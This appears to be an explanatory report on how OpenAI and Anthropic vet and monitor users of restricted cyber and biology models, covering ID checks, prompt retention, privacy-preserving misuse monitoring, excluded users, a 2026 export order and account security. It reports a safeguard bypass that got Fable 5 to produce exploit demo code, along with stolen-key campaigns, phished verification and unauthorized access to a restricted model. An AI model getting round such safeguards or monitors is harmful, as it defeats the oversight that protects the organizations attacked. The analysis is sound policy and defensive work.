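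The best evidence against the worst interpretation is a review of Persona's source code by the security firm Trail of Bits, which Persona (2026) reported in June. The review took three engineering weeks and found no evidence that the systems examined send biometric data to financial or law-enforcement databases, and no connection to the surveillance tool. Persona does let financial companies file money-laundering reports through its platform and lets customers check a person's details with the agency that issued the document. Source code doesn't show which of these functions OpenAI or Anthropic has turned on.

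Nobody has shown that OpenAI keeps a watchlist of all its users, or that Persona has reported an AI user to a government. The web address may simply refer to sanctions screening, which compares customers with a list. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI was already using Persona for this screening before it introduced organization verification in April 2025. Even that would be more than many applicants expect when they upload a driver's license. The two developers could remove much of the doubt by publishing which of Persona's checks they use.

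### An actual leak of identity documents

In Discord's 2025 breach, attackers got into a customer-support system run by an outside company, 5CA, and accessed the government IDs of about 70,000 users, along with selfies and other sensitive information. Persona's systems weren't involved. *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026), from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains that Discord had been routing ID uploads through its general support-ticket system. Discord has since moved them to specialist age-check companies.

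Trusted-access programs could repeat this mistake. Applicants who fail an automated check contact support, and some will attach a passport scan to prove the system wrong. The verification provider's protections and deletion schedule don't cover that scan. Anthropic reviews appeals inside Persona's platform, which avoids making such a copy itself, but it would also have to stop applicants from sending one.

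Using a specialist provider reduces the number of places where a document might be stored, but the provider also holds documents from many companies together. A break-in at Persona could expose customers of several AI developers, banks and social networks at once. Because attackers can't steal a deleted image, early deletion is the most dependable protection for applicants.

### Why developers keep prompts

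By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI doesn't train its models on API data unless the customer agrees. Individual Daybreak Blue users no longer benefit from that policy because they are limited to Codex. Infobae reported that OpenAI would train its AI on cybersecurity experts' chats.

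Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days. The rule also covers businesses that previously had zero data retention, under which the developer stores nothing after answering. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can see this data by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter.

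Anthropic requires data retention for everyone enrolled in the Cyber Verification Program, whichever model they use. A company that has been using Opus with zero data retention must give that up for its work in the program unless it has an exemption.

Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days, except for flagged conversations. It calls these cases rare, which may be true for ordinary customers, but they are probably more common among approved security teams, whose daily work resembles what the filters are designed to detect. Individuals on Pro and Max plans can opt out of having their chats used for training, but Anthropic may still use flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content or for safety research.

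Developers want these records because a classifier that sees one exchange at a time can miss misuse spread over many. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question might come from a defender, but together they suggest planning for an attack. Anthropic expected its retention rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't follow, but considered it essential.

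### What retention costs firms with confidential data

According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models that required data retention because storing proprietary data would violate privacy rules, including the GDPR. This overstates the GDPR's restrictions, which protect personal data rather than trade secrets and don't forbid all storage.

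Customers told Anthropic about more specific obstacles. A firm that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its clients and rewrite contracts. Legal privilege and drug-safety rules can also limit who may read a document, so an Anthropic reviewer who opened a flagged conversation might break those rules even while trying to help.

Whether a hospital can use a model that retains patient data can depend on its contract. A hospital that has signed OpenAI's healthcare addendum can process protected health information with eligible parts of the API, even under settings that retain data. It still has to worry about another copy of its patients' records.

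When a security team asks a model to examine its confidential code, the prompts contain the code and the answers describe its flaws. An attacker could use a month of those logs to break into the company, since flaws often take longer than that to repair. A penetration testing firm's logs would contain the same information about its clients.

Anthropic is exempting eligible organizations from data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 while it builds a longer-term solution. An organization with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can also use every model in the Cyber Verification Program with zero data retention for internal work. In October 2026, an exemption was the only way to join the program through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that didn't yet support the human review the program normally requires. Anthropic tells Bedrock customers to ask their account team about an exemption, which doesn't help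 small firms without an account team. Customers of Google's equivalent service have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

Even zero data retention has exceptions. Files that a customer uploads through a separate storage feature stay with Anthropic until the customer deletes them. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report.

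### Monitoring without letting staff read

Both companies have developed systems that look for patterns across many conversations without showing the text to their employees.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system designed with more than 100 companies, including large American banks. The customer can store its logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. The system wasn't generally available in early October 2026.

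OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its software also examines related conversations together. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity and decides whether to act. By late November, OpenAI listed several settings for customers approved for its retention controls and reserved the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers on particular models after written notice.

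| Setting | Where prompts and outputs are | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Mythos-class models | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer's cloud account | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention, for investigating or preventing severe risks | OpenAI may keep what its classifiers flag | OpenAI's reviewers |
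| OpenAI's Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's systems, encrypted | No OpenAI staff, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer's staff, who may choose to share it with OpenAI |

In August, OpenAI described an option in which it would store the data but only the customer would have the keys. In November, it described Private Retention without specifying who holds the keys. If only the customer held them, OpenAI couldn't give a court readable prompts.

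These systems keep employees from reading the prompts, but the developer's software still has to process them. The customer must trust that the software sends back only a narrow signal. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues for technical guarantees instead of policy promises. Confidential computing isolates data inside protected hardware while a program works on it, and remote attestation lets the customer check which program is running. Tetali, who works on this at OpenAI, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. An update, for example, replaces the program the customer checked.

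Under Anthropic's design, if the customer is a front company, sending it the flags warns the offender, and Anthropic doesn't explain what it would learn itself. OpenAI, by contrast, receives enough information to suspend the account, but it can't read the conversation to check whether the flag was a mistake. An honest customer may therefore have to reveal confidential prompts to regain access.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now also has to assign staff to handle the alerts. A large bank already has people for this. OpenAI's system is for eligible enterprise and API customers, so a researcher with a personal ChatGPT subscription gets no benefit from it.

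### Checks that reveal less about the applicant

Neither system hides who the applicant is. For that, the developer would have to change the identity check itself.

A provider can check an applicant's identity and tell the AI company only whether the applicant passed. Anthropic already uses this method for age when it suspects that a user is under 18. *Age assurance on Claude* explains that a company called Yoti checks the user's age from a selfie or a document and deletes the images as soon as it has finished. Anthropic receives only the result, but it still has the user's prompts and account details.

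A pass result is enough for an age check, because a person who is over 18 will stay over 18. But an approved penetration tester may misuse her access next month. The developer could close her account, but it couldn't recognize her if she passed the check again under a new email address, and investigators would have no verified name. The verification provider could prevent repeat approvals by keeping a code derived from each document, but then it would no longer be deleting everything.

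A digital credential can prove one fact about a person without revealing a whole identity document. Yoti's app, for example, lets a user share a verified "over 18" attribute, and Persona's Checkpoint similarly confirms a single attribute to the organization asking. A certification body could in principle issue a credential proving that someone holds an offensive security certificate without revealing that person's name. Anthropic currently doesn't accept digital IDs for identity checks, though it accepts Yoti's app for age checks.

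Even a credential that proves only one fact about its holder can help identify her. If it proves that she works on mosquito-borne viruses in a licensed American laboratory, perhaps only 30 people fit the description. The developer could use her prompts to narrow the group further.

Whether a developer can ban the holder depends on how the credential works. If it produces a new code each time, nobody can connect her visits, and she can return after a ban. If it always gives the same developer the same code, the developer can block that code but can also build a profile of her work. A sensible compromise gives each developer a different lasting code, so that OpenAI and Anthropic can't combine their records. The issuer could also cancel the credential if she lost her certificate. Investigators could identify her only if the issuer had kept a record linking the code to her name.

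With **a pseudonymous account and a sealed identity**, an independent company would check the applicant, keep her name and give the developer only an account number. The company would reveal the name under conditions set in advance, such as a court order or an agreement between the developer and an outside reviewer that serious misuse had occurred. The developer could ban the number, the company could refuse to issue the same person another one, and investigators could still get a name.

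This design fits trusted access better than the other two because honest researchers stay anonymous to the developer while attackers can still be traced. But waiting for approval to open a record could slow the response to an attack in progress. The company holding the names would be a target for hackers and governments, and the conditions for opening records could loosen over time. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes such an option in its program rules.

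Persona's arrangement with Anthropic is similar in that an outside company holds the documents, but Anthropic can open the records when it decides it needs to, under rules it writes itself. Keeping an applicant's identity sealed would require the company holding the records to be able to refuse Anthropic access.

Many users' prompts would identify them even if their identity records were sealed. A security engineer might paste in code with her employer's name in the comments, and a virologist's unpublished sequence may point to a single laboratory. To protect these users, the developer would also have to limit who can read their prompts.

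## Which legitimate users are left out

A researcher who doesn't want to give a developer her passport can stay out of these programs. Other legitimate users are willing to share theirs but still can't qualify, either because the developer considers people in their position too risky to approve or because of how the check happens to work.

As a rough test, an exclusion reflects a judgment of risk if the developer would still turn the applicant away knowing exactly who she was. Otherwise, it is a side effect of the rule. The table applies this test to the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic had in November and early December 2026, and to a US government order from June.

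| Cause | Example | Judgment or side effect? |
|---|---|---|
| No institution | Daybreak Red and Red Team Access accept only organizations | Judgment: the developer wants someone to supervise the user |
| Too new to have a record | Some small testing firms need a registration at least a year old | Judgment, based on a lack of evidence and not on bad evidence |
| Nationality | The US order of June 2026 | The government's judgment, about countries and not individuals |
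| Unsupported country | Daybreak isn't available in every region | Unclear |
| Under 18 | Daybreak refuses minors | Judgment about age, with no evidence of misuse |
| No hardware key | Individuals need one for Daybreak Blue | Judgment about account theft, not about the applicant |
| No paid plan | Neither cyber program accepts individuals on free plans | Mostly a side effect |
| No accepted document | Anthropic refuses photocopies and digital IDs | Side effect |
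| Unwilling to hand over identity data | Both companies require an identity check | Side effect |

A user's country is the hardest cause of exclusion to classify. OpenAI tells people in unsupported regions that it can't approve them under its "current identity-verification and eligibility requirements". That could mean that Persona can't check their documents reliably, that sanctions law forbids approval, or that OpenAI considers the region too risky. A defender there can't fix any of these problems by sending better evidence.

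OpenAI tightened its requirements for individuals during 2026. In June, it listed no minimum age, paid plan or hardware key among its rules. By November, individuals had to be at least 18 and have both a paid plan and a hardware key. Existing users had until October 1 to meet the security rules. Max Justicz, who found the Ubuntu flaw, says he joined by uploading a photo of his driver's license, which would no longer be enough.

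Buying a key isn't always enough, because OpenAI requires proof of the key's model during registration and currently rejects the TrustKey T110 and T120. The required security setting also isn't available on employer-managed accounts, so an engineer whose company hasn't applied for Daybreak would need a personal account with its own paid plan. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in methods for Defense Access and will stop accepting long-lived API keys.

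### Four applicants

The following applicants are invented, but the rules are real.

| Applicant | Highest access to seek | What stops them |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bug bounty hunter | Daybreak Blue at OpenAI, Defense Access at Anthropic | Higher tiers accept only organizations |
| Two-person testing firm, eight months old | Daybreak Red for its own security; Defense Access, or Red Team Access if it has a stronger proof | Anthropic's one-year rule, and both companies' limits on client work |
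| Postdoctoral virologist outside the United States | Rosalind Research, but only through her university | She can't apply alone, and OpenAI's plan for university labs covers only the United States |
| Biologist in a community laboratory | GPT-Rosalind, but only through the laboratory or a biodefense team | No OpenAI biology program accepts individuals |

The bug bounty hunter can use her access to confirm that a flaw is real, but she would need a higher tier to develop an exploit, and she can't apply for one.

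An independent researcher could have 20 CVE credits in her own name and still not qualify. Yet Anthropic accepts one recent credit as sufficient proof from a testing firm, if the credit is in the firm's name. She could register a company and report her next flaw under its name, though this would add little to the evidence of her skill and conduct. The company would also have to meet the tier's security requirements, and Anthropic could still refuse it.

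A recent CVE credit would also help the two-person firm, because the one-year rule applies only to small firms without such proof. Otherwise, the firm has to wait four months, and both testers must hold offensive security certifications. If only one of them does, waiting won't be enough. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak lists no minimum company age. At either company, though, the firm would need a further arrangement before using its access for paying clients.

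The virologist's chances depend mostly on her university. If it has an Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, it can apply for GPT-Rosalind and add her as a user. OpenAI also accepts applications for relaxed biology safeguards on its general-purpose models, but the applicant must have authority to represent the organization, which a postdoc rarely has.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, a postdoc can apply in her own name for a ChatGPT research workspace if she works at an eligible institution in a supported country and has published relevant research in the past three years. But OpenAI warns that joining a workspace doesn't automatically give her access to GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic's research credits don't guarantee access to all its models either. According to *Expanding support for scientists*, any researcher may apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but in August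 biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models.

A community laboratory is a shared workspace where members of the public can do biology. If the laboratory is a legal organization, it can apply to OpenAI for relaxed safeguards, but the research must fit the laboratory's mission. A laboratory that exists to teach beginners might struggle to justify vaccine work. OpenAI also asks organizations to mark which controls they have against misconduct and insider threats, such as anonymous reporting and periodic access reviews. It doesn't specify whether an organization without one of these controls can qualify, and a laboratory run by volunteers may have none.

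Her best chance may be OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which gives nonprofits, small companies and "other qualified research teams" free API access to GPT-Rosalind. The program would suit her if she were building a system to detect outbreaks, but not if she wanted to do basic research on a virus.

### The June 2026 order against foreign users

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

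The order was an export control, a legal restriction on giving sensitive goods or technology to foreigners. A US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that it was the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier AI model.

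Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration. It argued that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

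The cutoff was uneven. The order didn't mention Mythos Preview, the older model in Project Glasswing, and Techzine reported that some members, including the industrial security firm Dragos, could still use it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had an invitation to join the project but learned it could no longer have access.

Access came back in stages:

1. **June 26.** The Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. These were US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained restricted.
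2. **June 30.** The government lifted the export controls on both models.
3. **July 1.** Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide. It was still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

An unnamed source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions would get Mythos 5 in the first stage. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the government didn't reveal how it had vetted them. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing but wrote that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". Cyber defenders who weren't chosen had no published standard to meet and no application process.

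### Why an identity check couldn't enforce the order

Anthropic could already check identity documents through Persona and was expanding the circumstances in which it might ask for them. Gizmodo covered that change in June, in *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*, and considered it unlikely to bring Fable 5 back.

Many identity documents don't show nationality. Foreign residents of the United States can hold American driver's licenses, which Anthropic accepts. To enforce the order, Anthropic would have had to require a passport or similar proof of citizenship, and many Americans don't have a passport.

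The number of users was another difficulty. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. At Wybitul's estimate of $2 per identity check, verifying 100 million of them would cost $200 million, and users would have no access to the model while they waited.

Business customers pose a harder problem because an API key identifies the customer's account, not the person behind each request. An employee might type a question into an internal tool that passes it to the model without her name. National Law Review warns that companies might have to control these indirect routes too, including autonomous agents. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the country can count as an export.

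Choosing trustworthy organizations didn't solve this either. Anthropic had selected the partners that received Mythos 5, but they lost access along with everyone else. Two weeks later, the government approved a list of US organizations, which made the number of customers manageable, but American banks and utilities also employ foreigners. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether those employees could use the model.

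Anthropic says it resolved the problem by training a better classifier rather than by checking nationality. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls. A few days earlier, Wingrove and Metz had found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government, so the classifier may not have been the only reason. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests from honest users during ordinary coding.

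A developer could enforce a nationality rule on a small program by checking everyone's passport in advance and tying each request to a named user. Anthropic couldn't do that for a public model overnight. Even perfect enforcement would be a poor defense against misuse, because a foreign attacker could recruit an American or use an American's account. The rule would also exclude European defenders.

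### Should developers require an institution?

The main argument for requiring an institution is that it can supervise the people who use the model. OpenAI makes this argument in its biology terms, where it aims to identify "credible, well-governed life-sciences users". It asks for channels through which staff can report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for watching for insider threats. Someone working alone can't offer any of this, and has no colleagues who could notice and report misuse.

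A contract with an institution is also easier to enforce. OpenAI's terms make a university liable for misuse of its access, and the university can afford that liability, so it has reason to supervise its researchers. OpenAI could ask an individual to accept the same terms, but suing her would rarely be worthwhile.

Both arguments assume that the institution supervises its members. In a two-person company, whoever watches for insider misuse is also one of the two people who could commit it. Requiring a registered company therefore excludes solo researchers without guaranteeing much more oversight than they already have. A bug bounty program may supervise them better, because its rules define which systems they may test and its operator receives their findings.

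The rules also favor established companies. An accredited testing firm sends Anthropic a single proof, whereas a new competitor may spend its first year without the tools its rivals use. This matters most when a new model greatly speeds up the work, because the established firm can offer faster or cheaper tests while the newcomer waits. However, a small firm can apply for Red Team Access from an ordinary API account, without an Enterprise plan.

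Both companies partly accept the case for including independents. Anthropic lists open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters and individual researchers among the intended users of Defense Access. OpenAI offers open-source maintainers subsidized access through *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. The security researchers who signed the open letter against the Fable 5 ban also wanted defenders to keep their access, but they objected to the government's order, not the companies' affiliation rules.

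Maintainers have a particularly strong claim to access. When an AI model finds flaws in their software, they receive the reports and have to work out which flaws are real before fixing them. Many do this outside any job. Shutting them out would slow repairs, which already lag far behind discoveries. Defense Access covers this kind of checking, so the organization-only rule hurts maintainers mainly when they need a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real.

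It's much harder to estimate what share of vulnerability research is done by independent researchers. CVE credits are a poor guide because they may name a person without showing whether they found the flaw at work. Some people also have a job but do their research independently. Justicz works for a robotics startup and hunts for bugs as a hobby, so under an organization-only rule, the startup would have to apply for access for work it has no part in. His discovery shows that a hobbyist can find a severe flaw in widely used software, but one case can't show how common that is. A researcher could get a better estimate by sampling recent flaws in important software and asking the finders whether they did the work for an employer.

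The case for requiring users to belong to an institution is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, because the worst biological harm may be irreversible and biosafety committees already supervise some of the work. For cyber work, developers could instead ask that users be supervised by an employer, a bug bounty program, or an open-source foundation.

### Ways to admit more honest users

The simplest remedy is to require approval for fewer uses. In September, Anthropic changed its safeguards so that anyone could use Fable 5.1 to discover software flaws, though not to develop exploits. Anthropic says the new safeguards block 60% fewer harmless cyber requests. This helps an unverified teenager or a researcher without a passport as much as it helps a bank. But attackers gain the same access, so a developer can remove the approval requirement only for work it is willing to open to everyone.

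**Higher tiers for individuals.** OpenAI says a few individuals may get Daybreak Red as an exception, so its system can evidently accommodate them. It could turn the exception into a published route that requires a longer record and closer monitoring instead of an employer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an equivalent of Daybreak Blue for a biologist working alone. Such a tier could cover low-risk dual-use questions without giving access to the methods that worry developers most.

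Anthropic accepts research and conference talks as part of the evidence for in-house and government red teams, and it reminds applicants to make their bug bounty profiles visible. It could give an individual's public record the same weight. This would help the bug bounty hunter with 20 credits, because her record shows repeated good conduct as well as skill. It wouldn't help a talented beginner, and someone planning misuse could build a record first or buy an account that has one.

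An institution can sponsor people it knows. The head of a lab who joins Anthropic's plan for scientists can add the lab's researchers, although that plan doesn't give access to restricted biology capabilities. Red Team Access is less flexible, since a company can't add an outside tester whose work it knows well. A developer could let a client, a bug bounty platform or an open-source foundation sponsor such a tester for a fixed project, and revoke the sponsor's own access if it vouched carelessly. However, sponsorship also gives the sponsor power over the researcher, who might lose her access by changing jobs or quarreling with a supervisor.

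Manual review lets a person consider an application that doesn't fit the rules. The biodefense program works somewhat like this, because OpenAI asks applicants to explain their project, their team and how they will prevent misuse. OpenAI can't give detailed feedback on rejected proposals because there are too many, but applicants can revise and resubmit them.

Cost is the main limit on manual review. In the earlier invented example, the check rejected 999 honest applicants and nine malicious ones. Rereading all 1,008 applications at half an hour each would take 504 hours, or about three months of one person's work. A large AI company could afford that, but the reviewer would have to be good at spotting the nine malicious applicants.

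OpenAI's credits help only with cost. Applying for them doesn't guarantee eligibility or access to a model, so an open-source maintainer without an accepted identity document would still need another way to prove their identity.

### Reapplications and appeals

An applicant who believes OpenAI rejected her by mistake can retry the identity check if the system offers another attempt. But if her account remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision, grant her access or give details about the checks behind it.

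OpenAI gives some other users more recourse. Safety researchers who think it has wrongly suspended their accounts can appeal, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Suspension differs from rejection because the researcher loses an account she already had, but OpenAI may also have rejected a Daybreak applicant by mistake.

OpenAI apologized for a technical fault in its verification process, which it called "our error", but didn't automatically restore access to the affected Daybreak Blue users. They had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. It's unclear whether the fault had let people in without a proper check, which would make rechecking them reasonable, or had voided valid approvals. Either way, an honest user could permanently lose access because of OpenAI's mistake.

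Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and recommends this to anyone who can offer stronger evidence. Applicants can't edit or withdraw a submitted application, so they also have to reapply to correct a simple error, such as choosing individual instead of business verification. Anthropic aims to decide Defense Access applications within two days, so someone who made that error could have access nine days after the rejection.

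Reapplying is less useful to an applicant whose evidence was already complete. She can resend the same documents and hope that Anthropic reads them differently, but Anthropic doesn't promise that a second person will review the first decision. The same rule also lets a forger reapply about 40 times a year, at nine days per attempt.

A developer could make the process fairer by telling rejected applicants the general reason, such as an unreadable document, an unsupported country, missing evidence or a concern about risk. An attacker would learn little about the screening from the first three. If the concern is risk, the developer could withhold the details and send the case to a second reviewer who can reverse the decision. Publishing how many appeals succeed would give outsiders some idea of how often the developer turns honest people away.

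## Insiders, shared accounts and stolen credentials

A developer could approve only honest applicants and still end up helping a criminal, because the check tells it about the applicant only at the time she applies. After that, her access can go wrong in four ways:

- **Theft:** someone takes over her account or copies one of its keys.
- **Lending or sale:** she lets someone else use it.
- **Resale through a product:** an approved firm builds the model into a service, and outsiders use it through the firm's account.
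- **Insider misuse:** she uses her own access for something the developer didn't approve.

Stronger account security helps against theft because the account holder also wants to keep the thief out. It helps much less when the holder or her employer lets an outsider in, or when the holder herself misuses the access.

| Failure | What helps prevent it | What can reveal it | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
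| Theft | Hardware security keys, company-managed devices | Sign-ins from unfamiliar places, a sudden change in use | API keys that expire quickly, network limits |
| Lending or sale | Contract terms and the fear of losing access | Use from two places at once or around the clock | Suspension |
| Resale through a product | Separate approval for serving clients | Many unrelated tasks on one account | Keeping approved access out of customer-facing software |
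| Insider misuse | Background checks, access only for people who need it | Colleagues, logs, comparison with authorized work | User caps, suspension |

### What a hardware key stops

OpenAI says all individuals with Daybreak Blue have needed a hardware security key since October 1, 2026. Biometric Update had reported a date one month earlier. Users who turn off the required security setting or no longer have a qualifying key on their account can lose their approval. To get it back, they must fix the problem and repeat the identity check, and OpenAI may still refuse.

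The key works in three steps:

1. When she registers it, the key creates a pair of linked numbers for OpenAI's website. The private number stays on the device, and OpenAI stores the public one.
2. Each time she signs in, OpenAI sends a new random message. She touches the key, which uses the private number to sign the message along with the address of the website she is visiting.
3. OpenAI uses the public number to confirm that the signature came from her key, covers the new message and contains the right address.

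A thief in another country who knows her password can't produce this signature. A fake login page doesn't help him either, because any signature she made there would contain the wrong address.

But these steps don't identify the person touching the key. She can share her account by signing in on a friend's laptop, lending him the key, or registering his key as her second one. OpenAI would receive a valid signature each time. Requiring a selfie at every sign-in would make sharing less convenient, but she could take the selfie and then hand over the laptop.

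The protection against theft also has a gap. Only one of her two sign-in methods has to be a hardware key. The other can be a different kind of passkey. Some passkeys sync through a password manager, so a thief who broke into it might be able to sign in.

He might also wait until she has signed in. Her browser then holds a session token, which lets her continue without using the key again, and malware on her laptop may be able to copy it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes criminals who set up websites offering cheap access to AI models. The sites' software stole passwords, API keys and session tokens from visitors who installed it. If a victim reset an account, the software collected the new session too.

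Another group in the report attacked the identity check itself by sending victims to a fake verification website that relayed their answers to the real one. The victims completed a genuine check, while the criminals captured their documents and the verified session. Anthropic doesn't specify which companies' checks the group targeted.

Thieves sometimes bypass sign-in security by persuading support staff to reset an account. OpenAI's staff can't reset accounts that have the required security setting. A user who has lost her sign-in methods needs a recovery key she saved earlier, and must then wait 48 hours. If she has lost her recovery keys too, she may never get the account back.

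### API keys, devices and networks

A hardware key needs a person to touch it, so a company's software usually identifies itself with an API key instead, a secret string that it sends with each request. Anyone who copies the string can use it until it expires or the company cancels it.

In one of Anthropic's cases, hackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. In another, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so its requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. An attacker with a stolen key gets free use of the model and also makes the key's owner look responsible.

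A company can reduce the risk from stolen keys by replacing its keys often. If a key lasts seven days and a thief copies it at a random moment, he can use it for three and a half days on average. But if he can still get into the system where the company stores its keys, he can copy the next one.

Anthropic requires API keys for Defense Access to expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026, it won't allow API keys for this tier at all. It recommends that companies switch to Workload Identity Federation. Under this method, the cloud platform or other system that runs a company's program confirms the program's identity, and the program receives a temporary credential. The company then has no long-lasting secret that an employee could accidentally publish in code.

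| Anthropic's requirement | Defense Access until December 15 | Defense Access from December 15 | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Multi-factor | Phishing-resistant multi-factor | Phishing-resistant multi-factor | The same, plus single sign-on |
| API keys | Expire within seven days | Not allowed | Conflicting instructions | Conflicting instructions |
| Company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Not required | Not required | Required | Required, plus malware protection on managed devices |
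| Maximum users | No default limit for organizations | No default limit for organizations | 75 | 25 |

Anthropic gives conflicting instructions for the higher tiers. It tells applicants to replace API keys at least every seven days, but tells customers who use its developer console to turn the keys off. A company preparing an application should plan for the stricter rule.

Company-controlled devices make credential theft harder because the employer can keep them updated and remove dangerous software. Malware protection, which Anthropic lists only for Specialized Access, is the most direct defense against the theft of session tokens.

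Outbound network controls restrict where a company's computers can connect. They can stop malware from sending a stolen token to an attacker and keep an attack tool from reaching systems outside an authorized test.

OpenAI must also add an organization's internet address to an approved list before the organization can use GPT-6 Cyber. Someone who copied the key of the bank in the earlier example would have to send requests through the bank's network. This requirement does not stop the bank's own employees.

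Background checks are the only item on Anthropic's list aimed mainly at insiders. They may uncover a conviction or a false work history, but not a first offense or a grievance that develops later. Company-domain accounts help when someone leaves, because the employer can close the account that day.

### How much user caps help

Anthropic caps the number of people to whom an organization can give the riskier permissions. Each developer console administrator also counts toward the cap, so a company with many administrators has fewer places left for testers.

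An invented example shows the effect. Suppose each user has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the access or having someone steal it, and that each case is independent. With *n* users, the chance of at least one case in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

For 75 users this is about 7.2%, and for 25 users about 2.5%. The result depends heavily on the assumed risk:

| Invented yearly risk per user | 25 users | 75 users |
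|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| 1% | 22% | 53% |

The caps apply to each organization, not to the whole program. If 100 organizations each had 75 users, and each user had a 0.1% annual risk, the developer should expect seven or eight cases a year.

Independence is doubtful because colleagues share networks, software and managers. In the extreme case, one piece of malware would have a 0.1% chance of compromising all 75 users and would otherwise compromise none. The chance of any compromise would then be 0.1%, compared with 7.2% if accounts were compromised independently. The average number of compromised accounts would be the same, but the developer would have to prepare for a rarer and much larger incident.

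The formula also fails for a front company, where every user may be malicious. A cap of 25 gives such a company fewer accounts, but one may be enough to do harm. The cap is more useful in an honest company with thousands of employees, because its administrators have to decide who needs access.

### Lending and selling access

OpenAI's contract for organizations in its cyber program restricts resale and makes each customer responsible for everything done with its approved credentials. Customers may not share these credentials with outsiders and must notify OpenAI immediately if they suspect unauthorized use.

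These terms may deter an employee thinking of helping a friend, since a named person would have to explain the extra use, but someone planning to sell access has already accepted that risk. The buyer can also pay more than the account is worth to the seller, especially if the seller no longer needs it for work.

Brokers already sell stolen keys and session tokens to resellers, according to Anthropic, and the resellers replace each one when its usage runs out. An approved account could be worth more than an ordinary one because it allows work that ordinary accounts don't. Anthropic also reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programs. One group tried more than a dozen ways to get an unreleased Claude model and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, but never got the model.

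In April 2026, unauthorized users may have gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor. On April 21, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that a few people in a private online forum were using the model. They reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

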